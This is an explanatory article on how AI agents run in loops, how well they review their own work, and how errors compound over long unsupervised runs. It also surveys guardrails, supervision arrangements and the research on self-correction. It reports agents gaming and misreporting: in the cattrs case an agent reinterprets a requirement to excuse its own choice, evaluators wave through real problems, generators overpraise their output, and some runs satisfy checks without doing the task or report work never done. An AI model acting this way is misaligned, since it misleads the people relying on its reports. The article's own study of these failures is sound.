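# AI agents that plan, review and revise their own work: how they fail and how well they are secured

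## How an AI agent works through a task

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next, until it judges the task done. A chatbot replies to a prompt, but an agent can also open files, run programs, search the web and send messages, and it can keep going for hours. Programmers were the first to adopt agents in large numbers, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and companies now also use them for reports, support tickets and other office work.

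To do this, an agent needs access to what it works on, such as source code, mailboxes and servers. A company that uses one therefore has to ask whether it does good work unsupervised and whether its access is safe. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work. It concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet limited the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable. Authority here means what the user or organisation has permitted the agent to do, which is often much less than its access makes possible.

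### The model, the harness and the context

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out these actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes Claude Code as this kind of software, which provides the tools and manages the model's input.

To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for a single action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out if they allow it, and returns the result to the model as more text. Saying that an agent "decides" to do something is harmless if it means only that the model's output contained that request and no other.

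The context is the text the model can see at each step. It holds the user's request, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, and every earlier step with its result. It grows with each step, up to a maximum size. As a session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Rules that have to last belong in a separate file, which the harness reinserts with every request.

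An agent's access depends on where someone starts it. Claude Code, started in a project folder, can read the files there and use the terminal to run any command the user could run. If a programmer's laptop holds working credentials for the company's live database, the agent effectively has them too.

### The loop

Stripped of detail, the harness runs something like this:

```
context = standing instructions + tool list + request   # read the request

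repeat:
    output = model(context)                # plan, review or revise
    add output to context
    if output has no tool calls:
        return output                      # stop: the model judges the task done

    for each tool call in output:
        if the permission rules allow it:
            result = run(tool call)        # act
        else:
            result = "refused"
        add result to context              # observe

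    if turns or spending have reached the cap:
        stop with an error
    if context is nearly full:
        replace the older steps with a summary
```

In the basic agent loop, planning, reviewing and revising all happen in the same step, the call to the model. The loop has no mandatory review stage. A review happens if the model's next output is one, such as a tool call that reruns the tests or a paragraph that rechecks a draft and finds a mistake. Anthropic describes the work as three phases (gather context, take action, verify results) but adds that they blend together and that the model determines what each step requires. A question about code may need only the first phase, while a bug fix repeats all three several times.

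The run normally ends when the model responds without calling a tool. This depends only on the model's judgement, which may be wrong. Users can also cap the number of turns (passes through the loop) or the money spent. Anthropic considers running without a cap fine for well-scoped tasks but risky for a request like "improve this codebase".

The run also continues after a refusal. The harness puts a rejection message in the context in place of the result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

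Users can have a second model decide when an agent may stop working. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command that lets the user set a condition, such as a score of at least 90 on a web-page quality test within five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if the page doesn't meet it.

### A coding task, step by step

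Anthropic illustrates the loop with a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. Tests are small programs that check whether other code works correctly. The run below follows this example, with a pull request added at the end. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a team's shared code, and colleagues can inspect the change first.

1. The model calls the terminal to run the tests. Three fail.
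2. It reads auth.ts and the file that contains the tests.
3. It edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It saves the change on a separate branch, uploads the branch to the company's code-hosting service, and opens a pull request with a description that it has written itself.
5. It writes a closing message with no tool call, and the harness ends the run.

The model makes its first real judgement in step 3, when it treats the code as faulty and the tests as correct, although the tests could have been wrong instead. The test results are external feedback, meaning evidence that does not come from a model's opinion, and such feedback is a large part of why agents do well at programming. But the model still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and here it decides that three passing tests are enough.

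Up to step 3, everything stays on the programmer's machine, unless the tests themselves contact a company server. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo its edits. The agent first reaches a company system in step 4. Anthropic notes that the copies cover only file changes, not actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. A pull request is a mild case, since somebody can still decline to merge it, but the agent could have used the same terminal and credentials to deploy the change directly.

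### An office task, step by step

Agents do office work through the same loop, with different tools. Claude Code connects to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes unattended jobs at the software company Gusto that compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira, where staff keep their code, messages and task lists. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to its core systems, including those for customer records and support tickets.

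Suppose an employee at a firm like these asks an agent to write a monthly report on customer complaints, using a shared folder and the team's mailbox, and email it to a manager.

1. The agent searches the folder and the mailbox and reads whatever looks relevant.
2. It plans the sections, adds up the complaints by type, and saves a draft in the shared folder.
3. It rereads the draft against the sources and finds, say, that the total in the summary does not match the table.
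4. It corrects the total, rereads the draft, and finds nothing else to change.
5. It emails the report to the manager.
6. It writes a closing message, and the run ends.

This agent uses company systems from its first action. It reads from two of them, including the mailbox, which contains text from outsiders. Any of that text might be a planted instruction (a prompt injection). The agent writes to a shared folder in step 2 and takes an action that nobody can undo in step 5.

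The judgements are also harder to check than in the coding task. The model decides in step 1 which emails count as complaints and in step 4 that the report is finished, and there is no test suite to show whether it is wrong. A script can confirm the arithmetic, but whether the report gives a fair picture of the month is a matter of opinion, and only the model judges that before the email goes out. Anthropic advises users to give the agent checks that are as quantitative as possible. This is good advice, but such checks don't cover most of a report like this one.

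Some users require human approval at step 5. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured the tool not to automatically approve messages or emails to other people. With that setting, the agent could prepare the report alone but would need a person's approval to send it.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, another run of the loop with its own context. Anthropic explains that a subagent in Claude Code normally starts without the main conversation and returns only its final response. In the complaints example, one subagent could go through the mailbox and another through the folder, and the main agent would write the report from their two summaries.

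Having a subagent read and summarize emails saves context, since a thousand emails can be reduced to a page. But the main agent sees only the summary, so if the subagent misreads an email, the main agent can't tell the resulting error from a correct fact.

Subagents also multiply the number of actions a person would have to watch. A Claude Code feature for composing workflows can start hundreds of agents, and Anthropic recommends trying it on a small part of the work first. One of Anthropic's sample prompts sets up an hourly check of a feedback channel for bug reports, has agents explore three solutions to each bug in parallel, and has another agent review the solutions, with no person involved at any stage. Subagents' spending does count towards the user's spending cap. Once the total reaches the cap, Anthropic's harness starts no more subagents and stops those still running in the background.

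### What "without supervision" means

People use the phrase for at least four different arrangements.

- **A person approves each action.** The harness pauses before any tool call that could change something. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he verifies every tool call by hand when a session touches the company's live infrastructure.
- **A person approves only the plan.** The agent explores, changes nothing, and writes down what it intends to do. Once the person agrees, it carries out the steps without further questions.
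- **The agent asks only about exceptions.** Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a version of this in which a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack.
- **A person sees only the finished work.** The agent runs to the end, and somebody reads the pull request or the report afterwards.

Strictly, an agent works without supervision only in the last case and, if it asks about exceptions, between its questions. Approving a plan provides only limited supervision, because the approval comes before the agent has seen most of what it will find. A user of Claude Code can interrupt it at any moment, but not while asleep.

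Claude Code's current default, auto mode, sits between the third and fourth arrangements. A permission checker, a second model that decides whether a proposed action may run, reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking the user. According to Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. So for many users, Claude works for long stretches without supervision unless they change the settings.

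### How long the tasks and the runs are

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can take on comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs each agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

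So the horizon measures task difficulty. METR expressly rejects reading it as the time an agent can run by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

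The horizon has grown very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR has since added much longer tasks, and its latest update, dated 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays figures from the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

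The trend is well supported, but the figure of a week is less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

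The figure of a week also applies to a particular kind of task. METR's original suite consists mostly of self-contained software problems that a program can score, so it resembles the failing tests much more than the complaints report. Results are weaker on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from two AI companies and found that, at 80 per cent reliability,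 the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figures and 41 times longer than Google's.

There is no standard measure of how long agents run, only individual cases. Zhou told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and that by 5 a.m. it had finished, with three pull requests ready for him. His team uses long runs like this to improve the scores of its driving software. An agent studies the cases the software missed, drafts a proposal, runs experiments, and iterates on the results. The task suits unattended work because the score shows after each round whether the last change helped. Vorwerck's article is a customer story on the vendor's own site, and it does not report whether anyone merged the pull requests. It is evidence that people run agents for seven hours overnight, but it doesn't show how good the work is.

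### The kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop an agent's harmful actions. There are four kinds.

- **Instructions** are text in the context that tells the model what to avoid, such as a line in the project's standing file against touching the live database.
- **Trained behaviour** is what the developer has taught the model to do in general, such as declining a harmful request or asking before it deletes something.
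- **Approval** puts a decision between the tool call and its execution, and either a person or a permission checker makes it.
- **Enforced limits** are restrictions that hold whatever the model's output, such as a rule in the harness that rejects a certain command, or a sandbox, in which the operating system or the network blocks every action outside a set boundary.

Most companies combine these safeguards. At Nuro, Vorwerck reports, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright in their settings, including the one that deletes a folder and its contents, and leave the permission checker to judge the rest. Instructions and training act earlier in the loop, during the call to the model, and make a harmful request less likely. Approval and enforced limits act after the model has made a request, and can stop it even when the model has completely misjudged the task.

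## What an agent's review of its own work can catch

In the office task above, the agent corrected a wrong total in its complaints report, reread the report, found no other mistakes and sent it. The final rereading is useful only if the agent would have noticed a remaining mistake. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure how often models notice mistakes in their own work.

In self-review, a model checks its own output in the same session, with the whole conversation still in its context. In fresh-context review, a model is given the output but not the conversation that produced it. This reviewer can be a new run of the same model or a different model, perhaps from another company, that was trained differently and so may have different blind spots. External feedback, such as a test result or an error message, is separate from both kinds of review.

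When an agent reruns the tests on auth.ts and reads the result, the test program does the checking, though people often say that the agent checked its own work. Much of the early optimism about self-correction came from experiments that did not separate an agent's own review from external checks like this one.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, with no extra training:

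```
draft = model(task)
repeat up to 4 times:
    feedback = model(task, draft)
    if feedback contains a stop signal:
        break
    draft = model(task, all earlier drafts and feedback)
```

The feedback prompt contained examples of criticism that pointed to a particular phrase or line and proposed a concrete change. When asked to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43 with specific feedback, 31 with generic feedback and zero with none.

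The gains depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25 to 75 per cent, and the score for writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given words rose from 15 to 45. The score for school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1, because the model hardly ever found anything wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was five points or more.

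*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for agents that attempt the same task several times. An actor makes an attempt and an evaluator scores it. Another model call then turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson, and the actor receives the last few lessons when it tries again. An agent using this loop completed 130 of 134 household chores in a text-based game. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the loop solved 91 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

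The evaluator differed between experiments. For the chores, it could be a rule that called for a lesson whenever the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote tests and ran them. For question answering, the evaluator compared the answer with the correct one. So the agent "reflected" on a wrong answer only after learning from an answer key that it was wrong, and detecting the error without a key is most of the difficulty.

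### What happens without an answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could correct its own answers without an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using that review, for up to two rounds. They called this intrinsic self-correction and compared it with the same procedure when an answer key was used to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

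| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key helped because it prevented the model from changing a correct answer. Without it, GPT-3.5 spoiled more maths answers than it corrected. According to Huang and colleagues, performance collapsed on common-sense questions because they were multiple-choice, the wrong options looked relevant, and a prompt to look for problems nudged the model towards another option.

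Revision is also less likely to help a strong model, because fewer of its first answers are wrong. GPT-4 initially got 95.5 per cent of the maths problems right, so revision could correct at most the other 4.5 per cent and risked spoiling the rest. To break even, the probability of correcting a wrong answer would have had to be about 21 times the probability of spoiling a right one.

The same paper found two other flaws in earlier claims. Debate between several copies of a model was less accurate than a simple majority vote over the same number of answers. With nine answers, debate scored 83.0 per cent and voting scored 88.2 per cent. Some of Self-Refine's success also came from a weak first prompt. In a task where the model had to include given words, the feedback prompt described the requirement more fully than the original request did. With a better request, the first draft scored 81.8,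 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### What has changed since

These were 2023 models with no tools, answering short questions. The most important change for agents is that they now have tools, so a coding agent can check its code by running it. That doesn't refute the result, which was about correction without outside evidence, but that situation is now less typical of coding.

Developers have also trained models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several turns of correction, and S²R trains models to check and correct their work, with separate signals for the final result and the steps towards it. Reasoning models already do some reviewing in the long deliberations they write out before they answer, so asking them to check again adds another round of review.

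An extra round of review may not help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that the accuracy of small models, including reasoning models, eventually falls as self-correction gets longer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are deeper. This makes sense if strong models have already caught the easy mistakes while drafting.

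*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues for asking whether self-correction helps on each task instead of in general. Older results fit this view. Checking whether a sentence contains 30 given words is much easier than writing one that does, but checking a chain of mathematical reasoning can be about as hard as producing it.

### Review as a noisy test

A reviewer that returns only "pass" or "fail" can be treated like a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a draft is right with probability *q*, and the reviewer fails good drafts at rate *f* and passes bad ones at rate *m*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a draft is right once it has passed is:

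```
P(right given pass) = q(1 - f) / ( q(1 - f) + (1 - q)m )
```

If 60 of 100 drafts are right (*q* = 0.6), and a reviewer wrongly fails a tenth of the good ones (*f* = 0.1) and passes half of the bad ones (*m* = 0.5), then 54 good drafts and 20 bad ones pass. The probability that an approved draft is right is 54/74, or 73 per cent, up from 60 per cent before review. That is a useful improvement, but more than one in four approved drafts are still wrong.

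If the reviewer instead passes 80 per cent of the bad drafts (*m* = 0.8), 32 bad drafts pass along with the same 54 good ones. The probability that a passed draft is good is then 54/86, or 63 per cent, which is three percentage points higher than without the review. The reviewer also fails 14 drafts, six of them good, and an agent that tries to correct those six may well damage them. At *m* = 0.9, the reviewer would pass good and bad drafts equally often, so a pass would give no information about whether a draft is good.

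The value of *m* depends on which bad drafts the reviewer sees. A model might catch most errors in other people's work and still miss most of its own, because it already accepted those errors when writing the draft. If it misread the request, it will probably check the draft against the same misreading.

For the same reason, repeating a review can be nearly useless. Two reviewers with *m* = 0.5 whose mistakes are independent would raise the probability from 60 to 83 per cent. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at the 73 per cent reached after one review, however many times the draft passes.

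### When the agent has already excused the error

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe how a coding agent can share an error with its reviewer even though the requirement is plainly visible. They define specification satisficing by three conditions: the agent raises a choice that would meet a requirement as written, commits to another that does not, and accepts that second choice because it looks good enough on premises of the agent's own that do not follow from the task description. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough.

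Their example is a task in cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The task was to add partial conversion, which keeps the fields that convert successfully even if others fail. A method called `refine` then had to repair the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted.

The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. But with that design, a failed field that the new data didn't cover would lose its original error message, which the agent wanted to keep, though nobody had asked it to. So it merged all the old input with all the new, which allowed new data to overwrite fields that hadn't failed. In its reasoning it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and then reinterpreted the phrase to fit its design. The code failed two of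 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

A later self-review would have this reinterpretation in its context. Asked whether it had made a mistake, the agent could quite consistently answer no.

Wang and Zhang therefore avoid asking about mistakes. Just before the agent starts coding, their method, SATISFIX, sends it a message that appears to come from the task description's maintainers. The message asks where the agent has decided that a requirement could be handled differently from the text, and why. As an adviser, the agent can report such a choice without regarding it as an error. The next message discloses that the maintainers did not send the first one and that the task is unchanged. It then has the agent list the alternatives and plan how to check each reported choice against the description. In the cattrs case, the agent returned to its first design, and the code passed all 69 tests.

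They used GPT-5.6-Luna to compare the method with other forms of self-correction on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, and averaged the results over four runs.

| Method | Tasks passed (%) | Input tokens per task (millions) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.25 | 3.37 | $0.64 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24 | 10.14 | $2.02 |
| Checking each requirement in turn (DeCRIM) | 44.25 | 3.39 | $0.65 |
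| Checking with a program the model writes (ProgCo) | 46.24 | 4.12 | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22 | 4.80 | $0.90 |

Self-Refine scored two points higher than the agent alone, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, and used three times as many input tokens. ProgCo executes a program that the agent writes to check a requirement, but if the agent has misread the requirement, the program will probably contain the same misreading. Executing a test gives independent evidence about how the code behaves, but much weaker evidence that this behaviour is what the user wanted.

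SATISFIX's lead over the unmodified agent is about three standard errors, which is fairly solid, but its lead over Self-Refine is less than two. The evidence for the paper's explanation of the gain is weaker still because it comes from single runs. The full method passed 56 of the 113 tasks in its first run, the unmodified agent passed 49, and an agent that was simply given the task description again and asked to check its plan for mistakes passed 50. These results support the explanation, but the differences are only six or seven tasks.

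### A fresh session or a different model

If the agent's excuses in the conversation are the problem, an obvious remedy is to review the work without the conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this and a stronger remedy, changing the model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all, and Song compared ten ways of reviewing the artifacts over 900 sessions.

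A single review found fewer than half of the errors, whichever model did it. Claude found 28 per cent in the session where it wrote the artifact and 27 per cent in a fresh one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 38 per cent, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20 per cent. On a combined score that also counted false alarms, neither the same-session review nor the GPT-5.4 review differed significantly from the fresh Claude review. A second round of review in the original session did significantly worse.

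The clearest benefit came from combining models. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 per cent). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 22 points.

The mixed reviews may have found more errors than the Claude-only reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because diversity helps. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, which is not a significant difference. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the software may have undercounted what Claude found. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The headline figures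 came from the first of three runs, in which Claude's fresh reviews did unusually well. Across other pairings of runs, the mixed reviews found between 45 and 57 per cent of the errors and the Claude-only reviews found between 30 and 43 per cent.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about self-review, because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after the artifacts were finished. The original conversation therefore contained no reasons for the errors that a reviewer might defend. An agent like the one in the cattrs case has argued itself into its error. Removing the conversation ought to help most in that case, which Song's result that a fresh session makes little difference doesn't cover.

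Which reviewer scores best also seems to depend on the kind of work. On code, a fresh Claude review had the best combined score, 41 against 37 for GPT-5.4, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 led 42 to 25. Song did not test these differences for significance, and any explanation for them is a guess.

### Separating the builder from the judge

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness that divides work among three agents to address two problems. Agents lost coherence on long tasks, and they praised their own output even when it was plainly mediocre. They overpraised their work most often in visual design, where no test can determine quality, but also on tasks with checkable results.

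In the harness, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicks through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and grades it against set criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the work goes back to the generator with a description of what failed. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator agree on a written list of what counts as "done". For one round of work on a level editor, the list had 27 items.

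Separating the roles did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer had to spend several rounds reading its logs, finding judgements that seemed wrong, and rewriting its instructions. Separation still helped, because making a standalone evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

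Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent on a request for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked fine, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, with some rough edges, but cost more than 20 times as much. This is one example, and the two runs also differed in planning and spending, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

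With the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the generator handled many tasks reliably by itself, and the evaluator became unnecessary overhead for those. In the formula, this is the case where *q* is already close to one, so a reviewer can add little. The evaluator was still worth running on work near the limit of the model's ability. In a four-hour, $124 build of a music production program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

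### Whether models favour their own work

It is tempting to put all this down to vanity, and there is some evidence against that explanation where a program can verify correctness.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a constraint software can check, such as answering entirely in capitals. They paired each draft with a small edit that the software confirmed would fix it. They then offered the edit to the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and to a model from another family that had not seen the draft before. The models that had written the drafts rejected the edit 15 per cent of the time and the other models 20 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero.

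The experiment used mid-range models, the outside models varied widely in strictness, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect smaller than about 13 points. It also tested only whether models would accept a correct fix to their own work when shown one. An agent reviewing its own work must first notice that something needs fixing, and a model that judges proposed edits fairly may still fail to think of them itself.

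In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models choose the better of two coding solutions without knowing who wrote them. The only clear case of self-preference was Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time, while a neutral model chose Haiku's 63 per cent of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed comments, documentation and other stylistic features. Haiku seems to have favoured its own solutions because they were well documented.

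So where correctness can be checked, shared premises look like a bigger problem than favouritism. Favouritism may matter more for the complaints report because, as Guey and Bougault point out, earlier studies found self-preference most clearly when models judged the quality of free-form text. An agent makes that kind of judgement when it decides that its report gives a fair picture of the month.

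### Reviewers that reject correct work

Good drafts that fail review (*f*) matter as well as bad drafts that pass (*m*), because an agent usually changes something after a failed review.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, some correct and some with a bug, and asked whether each met its written requirement. The models rejected many correct programs, and rejected more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26 to 73 per cent. Asking a model to explain and fix any fault seems to encourage it to find fault with correct programs.

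In November, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found much lower rates of false rejection. On the original programs with the original scoring, the longer prompt produced false rejections in 20 per cent of cases, against an average of 61 per cent in the first study. Farrag also found that some of the programs labelled correct were not. The tests supplied for one benchmark defined their checks but never ran them. Of the 135 programs that were still labelled correct after an initial audit but that at least one reviewer had rejected, 77 turned out to be defective, many of them only on unusual inputs such as very large numbers.

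After the last correction to the labels, the reviewing models rejected 3.7 per cent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9 per cent when they also had to explain and fix, down from 10.6 and 16.0 per cent. The corrected rates may be somewhat too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in the programs that the models had rejected. The models accepted about one per cent of the buggy programs under either prompt.

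If we put these numbers into the formula with *q* = 0.6, the probability that an approved program is right rises from 60 to 99 per cent. But the programs were short functions with written requirements, and the reviewers had not written the code. The same models would presumably do worse on a change spread over many files, and the formula does not imply that *m* would be the same when the reviewer is the author and has already explained the error away.

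Even a low rate of false rejection causes problems when most of the work is good. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, a reviewer that explains and fixes bugs will flag about ten buggy programs and five good ones. The model's fixes passed the tests 93 per cent of the time when the bug was real, but when it changed a correct program, the result failed the tests or would not run 29 per cent of the time. An unattended agent that applies all its corrections will therefore break some working code. A harness that reruns the tests after each correction, and keeps the earlier version if the new one fails, is safer.

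### When review helps

Review helps most when it brings in information that the author lacked. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness found that a record button didn't work by pressing it, which rereading the code would not have required. A second model can add information from its training that the author's training didn't include, although nobody can say in advance what that will be.

An agent can catch some of its own errors without new information. With Self-Refine, a model can catch a missing word by looking again, and SATISFIX gets better results from the same model and task description by changing the question. In both cases, the evidence was already in the context, but the model had not used it on the first pass.

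Outside evidence does not always help. Farrag also gave the reviewers the results of running each program on the examples printed in its requirement. This lowered false rejections by only 1.5 points, and it had no clear effect with the corrected labels. This is probably because the programs were short enough for the models to work out the results by reading the code, so the results added little new information.

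Models often lack knowledge that a company's own staff have. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied a review system at the Japanese company GA technologies. They had a model review past code changes, in up to three attempts, without seeing the comments that human reviewers had left. For 627 of 974 comment threads, or 64 per cent, the model never made an equivalent point. This is not a general rate of missed errors, because earlier steps had already screened most of the comments for usefulness, and another model judged whether two comments matched. But it suggests that much of human review draws on local conventions and history that are absent from the code.

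The company turns such comments into written rules for its AI reviewer, which starts without access to the conversation that produced the code. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to apply, and 94 of them led to a comment with a recorded code change. This is a modest yield, and some of those changes might have happened without the rules.

The agent with the complaints report can check the total in the summary against the table because it has both. If it has misjudged which emails count as complaints, it will probably repeat the mistake when it rereads the same mailbox, and a fresh session may do the same. With a definition of "complaint" from the manager, or the month's count from the support-ticket system, the agent could find the error before the email goes out.

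## How long unsupervised runs go wrong

A mistake that gets past review does more damage in a long run, because later steps build on it. If the agent writing the complaints report counts one type of complaint twice, the table, the summary and the email to the manager will all contain the wrong total. Long runs can also fail without any single wrong step. The agent may lose track of the request, stop before it has finished, satisfy a check without doing the task, or report work that it hasn't done.

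### How errors add up

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Over ten steps, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

Agents can also notice an error and fix it. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that the agent later repairs, and *n* the number of steps. Then:

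```
P(no error left at the end) = (1 - e(1 - r))^n
```

If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps (*e* = 0.01) and repairs 90 per cent of those errors (*r* = 0.9), only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises to about 90 per cent. An agent that never repaired its errors would need to be 99.9 per cent reliable at each step to do as well.

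Small models repair far less than that. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of multi-turn tasks, in which a stronger model marked the errors. Between 79 and 96 per cent of runs contained an error, depending on the set, and the agent recovered from only about 19 per cent of its erroneous steps. With *r* = 0.19, the formula gives 44 per cent, not much better than with no repair. The much larger models in commercial agents presumably repair more.

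For a step that nobody can undo, *r* is zero however good the agent is at noticing mistakes, so a check helps only if it happens before the step. Once the complaints report has been emailed to the manager, for example, the agent can send a correction but can't unsend the report. If 20 of the 100 steps are of this kind and the agent repairs nine in ten errors on the rest, the chance of a clean run falls from 90 to about 75 per cent.

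### Why the formula misleads

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90 tasks out of 100, but misunderstands the other ten and gets a tenth of its steps wrong on those. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per step. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent almost never succeeds on the ten it misunderstood, but it finishes the other 90 per cent without an error, while the formula predicts only 37 per cent.

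Real agents seem closer to this second picture. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with some runs going fine and others failing catastrophically, and says researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen. This bimodal pattern fits METR's finding that, on most tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or never did.

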